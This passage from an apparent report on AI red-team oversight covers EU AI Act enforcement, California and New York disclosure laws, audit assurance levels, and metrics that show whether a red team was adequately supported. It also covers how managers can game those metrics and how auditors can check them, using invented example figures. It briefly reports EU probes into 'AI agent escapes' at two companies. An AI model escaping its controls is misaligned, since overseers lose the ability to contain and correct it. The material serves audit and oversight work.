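The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The first requests for information, sent later that month, covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*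 gives 29 August.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A month later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The AI Act exempts some research, but the sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This matters for red teams because most of their work happens before release.

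At that point the Commission said it had only sent the two companies requests for information, so it had not ruled against either on how much compute or staff is "adequate". Regulators also rely heavily on what companies tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

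A red teamer can supply some of that evidence. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others who work with model developers. If a company claimed an adequate compute budget but never delivered it, a red teamer there could send the office the original request and a record of the compute the company provided.

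### State laws and the White House accord

American rules focus on disclosure by developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach.

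Neither law sets a minimum testing time or specifies the models, compute or staff a red team should have. A company could comply by publishing an accurate account of a rushed test. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor can compare the published account with the records.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could have the controls, the auditor and the committee and still give its red team only one week and a thousand queries, so the accord's value to a red team depends on what the auditor and the committee ask to see.

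### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's finding that a red team was well supported may rest on the company's own summary or on a month spent examining its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. These are separate from the AL1 to AL3 scale for outside evaluators, which describes what testers receive.

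AAL-1 is a time-bounded audit that mainly covers a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider it the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. At AAL-3, auditors take even fewer assumptions for granted. AAL-4 is continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

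Suppose a company claims that its red team received 18,000 chip-hours last year. An AAL-1 auditor might accept a signed statement. For AAL-2, she would probably want the scheduling software's logs and interviews with the red team. At AAL-4, she would also have to establish that nobody had altered the logs. For questions about resources, AAL-2 is about the lowest level worth paying for, because the company has a reason to exaggerate. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have access to compute allocations, governance records and staff.

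One proposal is that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. If an auditor decides in March that a team with five attack researchers is large enough, and two of them leave in April, the company should stop citing her conclusion. The proposal also calls for occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

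Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing. The paper also doesn't specify how many chip-hours are enough, so an auditor has to judge that from the company's own figures.

### Five figures to collect

A company can calculate five useful figures from records it should already have:

1. the share of material changes that the red team tested before staff started using them;
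2. the compute delivered to the team as a share of what it requested;
3. the number of working days between the final release candidate and the decision to release;
4. the share of serious findings that engineers fixed and the red team successfully retested;
5. the share of major decisions that a finding changed.

Suppose the coding assistant's developer makes 40 material changes in a year, including four new model versions and six new tools or permissions. (All these numbers are invented.) In January, the board receives this summary:

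| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Changes tested before staff use | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Compute delivered | 18,000 of 20,000 chip-hours (90%) |
| Median time from final candidate to decision | 22 working days |
| Serious findings fixed and retested | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Major decisions changed by a finding | 3 of 10 (30%) |

These look like the results of a well-supported team. The median time even exceeds the EU code's 20 days. But one director asks for the figures for each model version:

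| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the team test it before staff use? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chip-hours requested | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chip-hours delivered before the decision | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Working days from candidate to decision | 24 | 22 | 4 | 22 |
| Serious findings before the decision | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

In autumn, a competitor launched a similar product and managers hurried to respond. Staff started using the new version on a Monday, and managers approved its release that Friday. The red team was still waiting for its accounts when customers got the new version the following week.

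Each figure in the summary hid this in a different way. Thirty of the 40 changes were routine updates to filters and prompts, and the team tested all of them, so missing one model version and one permission only slightly lowered the overall share tested. The team tested only three in four model versions. Extra compute in the other seasons made up for 3,000 of the 5,000 hours missing in autumn. If the company counts no more than 100% of each request, the compute figure drops from 90% to 75%. A single very short period barely changes the median.

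The 80% repair rate is the most misleading figure, because an untested version can't lower it. Nobody had looked for flaws in the autumn version, so it had no known flaws to count as unrepaired.

The board should see the worst result for each measure next to the average, with new models and new permissions listed separately. It could also require the red team to test every new model and permission, and require a named executive to accept in writing the risk of any exception.

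A regulator might have noticed the autumn release sooner, since the Code asks for a full assessment before a model goes on the market. A developer can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. But the Code also allows a single Model Report to cover several models when readers need to consider them together to understand the assessment. A regulator who receives a combined report should ask for the testing time and compute for each model.

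### How people can game the figures

Managers who know that the board reads these numbers will try to improve them, and the easiest way is often to change the definitions.

| Measure | How someone can game it | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes tested | Call a change minor, or call staff use an "experiment" | The full deployment log, with the reason for each classification |
| Compute delivered | Persuade the team to request less, or deliver the hours too late | The original test plan, every version of the request and the scheduler's dated logs |
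| Days to decision | Declare a candidate final and keep changing it, or delay the team's accounts | Version numbers of the tested and released models, and the dates the accounts opened |
| Findings fixed | Lower the severity, merge separate findings, or retest only the original attack | Each finding's first rating, all later changes and the retest transcripts |
| Decisions changed | Count delays that had other causes | Dated minutes, the finding itself and the plan before anyone reported it |

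An auditor can check a random sample of the deployment log instead of reading all of it. Suppose engineers classed 200 changes as minor, but 20 of them should have gone to the red team. If she picks 20 of the 200 at random, she has roughly a 90% chance of finding at least one misclassified change. She should have someone outside the product team pull the log, because a list prepared for the audit may leave out the awkward entries.

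Compute requests are harder to check because a discouraged team may ask for less than it needs. If the team asks for 10,000 chip-hours in spring and gets 5,000, it may ask for only 5,000 in summer and receive all of them. The share of requested compute granted rises from 50% to 100%, although the team has no more compute than before. The auditor should ask which tests the team dropped from its plan and how much compute each would have needed.

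The start date matters most when counting the days of testing before a decision. The 22 working days in summer might include six when the team had no access and three when a bug made the model unusable, which would leave 13 days of testing. The auditor can use the query logs to count the days on which the team ran tests.

The fifth measure has no ideal value. If findings never change a decision, the assistant may be very safe or managers may be ignoring the red team. If they change nearly every decision, the product team may be sending poor candidates and relying on the red team to catch its mistakes. A better check is to ask the red team which three findings it thinks should have mattered most and ask managers what they did about each one and why. At OpenAI, leaders can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations (Future of Life Institute, 2025), so a director there could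 ask how many they rejected and read the reasons.

### Why counts of findings and attacks mislead

Neither the number of attacks a red team ran nor the number of flaws it found shows whether the team had enough support. Companies like to report these numbers because they are easy to collect and sound impressive.

A program can generate 100,000 variations of one malicious email overnight, but these near-copies add little information. A team that tries 40 new ideas in the same time may find far more.

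The number of findings depends on how safe the product is, but also on how the team searches for flaws and counts them. If the team reports 60 findings in spring and 30 in summer, engineers may have made the assistant safer, two red teamers may have left, or someone may have started merging similar reports. Targets make the count even harder to interpret, because a team that has to report 50 flaws a quarter can split one flaw into five, and a team whose bonus depends on a falling count can stop looking.

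Planted flaws are more informative. An engineer outside the red team adds ten known weaknesses to a copy of the assistant, such as a filter that ignores code comments, without telling the team. If the team finds six, its estimated detection rate for flaws of this kind is 60%, but with only ten flaws the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. Still, if the rate drops from eight in ten to three in ten after a budget cut, the sponsor has a reason to investigate. The engineer must keep the altered copy away from customers.

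The company can also compare two groups that test the same version without sharing notes. Suppose the internal team finds 20 serious flaws, outsiders find 10, and four appear on both lists. The outsiders found a fifth of the internal team's 20. If they also found a fifth of all serious flaws, there are 10 × 5 = 50 in total. The two groups together found 26, so about 24 are still undiscovered.

This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. But both groups tend to find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning that many flaws may remain than as proof that few do. The company can also lower the estimate by giving the outsiders hints from the internal list, so an auditor should check what information the outsiders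 received before they started.

### Asking the red team

Records show what the team requested and received, but not what it has given up asking for. The auditor should interview several red teamers alone and ask each which test they most wanted to run and why they didn't. If three people independently mention the same refused request for a helpful-only model, she can look for it in the access log. If it isn't there, someone may have refused it in conversation, and the sponsor should make sure future requests are logged.

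A survey can cover more people, but it doesn't protect anonymity well in a small group. In a red team of nine with one statistician, a complaint about sample sizes is easy to trace. The company could survey all safety and security staff as one group and have an outside firm hold the individual answers. The auditor should also contact people who left the team during the year, because they can describe the refused requests without worrying about their next promotion.
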